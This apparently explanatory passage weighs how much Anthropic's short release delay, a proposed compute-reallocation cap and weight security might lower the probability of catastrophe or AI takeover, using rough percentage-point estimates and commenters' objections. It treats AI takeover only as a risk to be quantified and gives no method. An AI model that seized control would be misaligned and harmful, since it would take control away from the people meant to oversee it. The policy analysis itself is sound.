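As with longer delays, the reduction in risk depends on how much progress safety researchers make in that time. If a year's delay would lower the probability of catastrophe by 10 percentage points and every day helped equally, two and a half days would lower it by about 0.07 points, or 1 in 1,460, which is a large reduction for one company's decision. If safety researchers need at least a year to achieve anything useful, two and a half days would not lower it at all.

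People who study the question disagree even about how much a one-year delay would help. Gould and Bostock quote Amodei's September claim that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) propose limiting the share of computing power that companies use to make AI more capable. They roughly estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would postpone the rapid acceleration of AI research by a year. They think this would most likely not be enough to prevent an AI takeover, and want governments to use the year to agree on something more lasting. But a measure that would fail in most cases can still be valuable. If the year lowered the probability of a takeover from 60% to 50%, the cap would be one of the best safety measures ever adopted, even though a takeover would still be as likely as not.

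The benefit of Anthropic's delay may also have little to do with when dangerous capabilities arrive. The company wanted the six weeks partly to protect its model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, from theft. If better security stops a criminal group from stealing the model, the risk falls even though AI progresses almost on schedule. But a commenter under StanislavKrym's post wondered whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining some models and would have spent the six weeks on later stages of training anyway. If so, the delay changed very little, and even the estimate of two or three days is too high.

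Another commenter there considered what happens if a careful company falls behind. In his example, there is about an 80% chance that things go right if Anthropic builds advanced AI quickly, but only about 60% if somebody else does. Losing the lead would then raise the risk by 20 percentage points. If the delay raised the chance of losing the lead by even 1 percentage point, it would add 0.2 points to the risk, about three times the reduction from the two and a half days in the more hopeful calculation.
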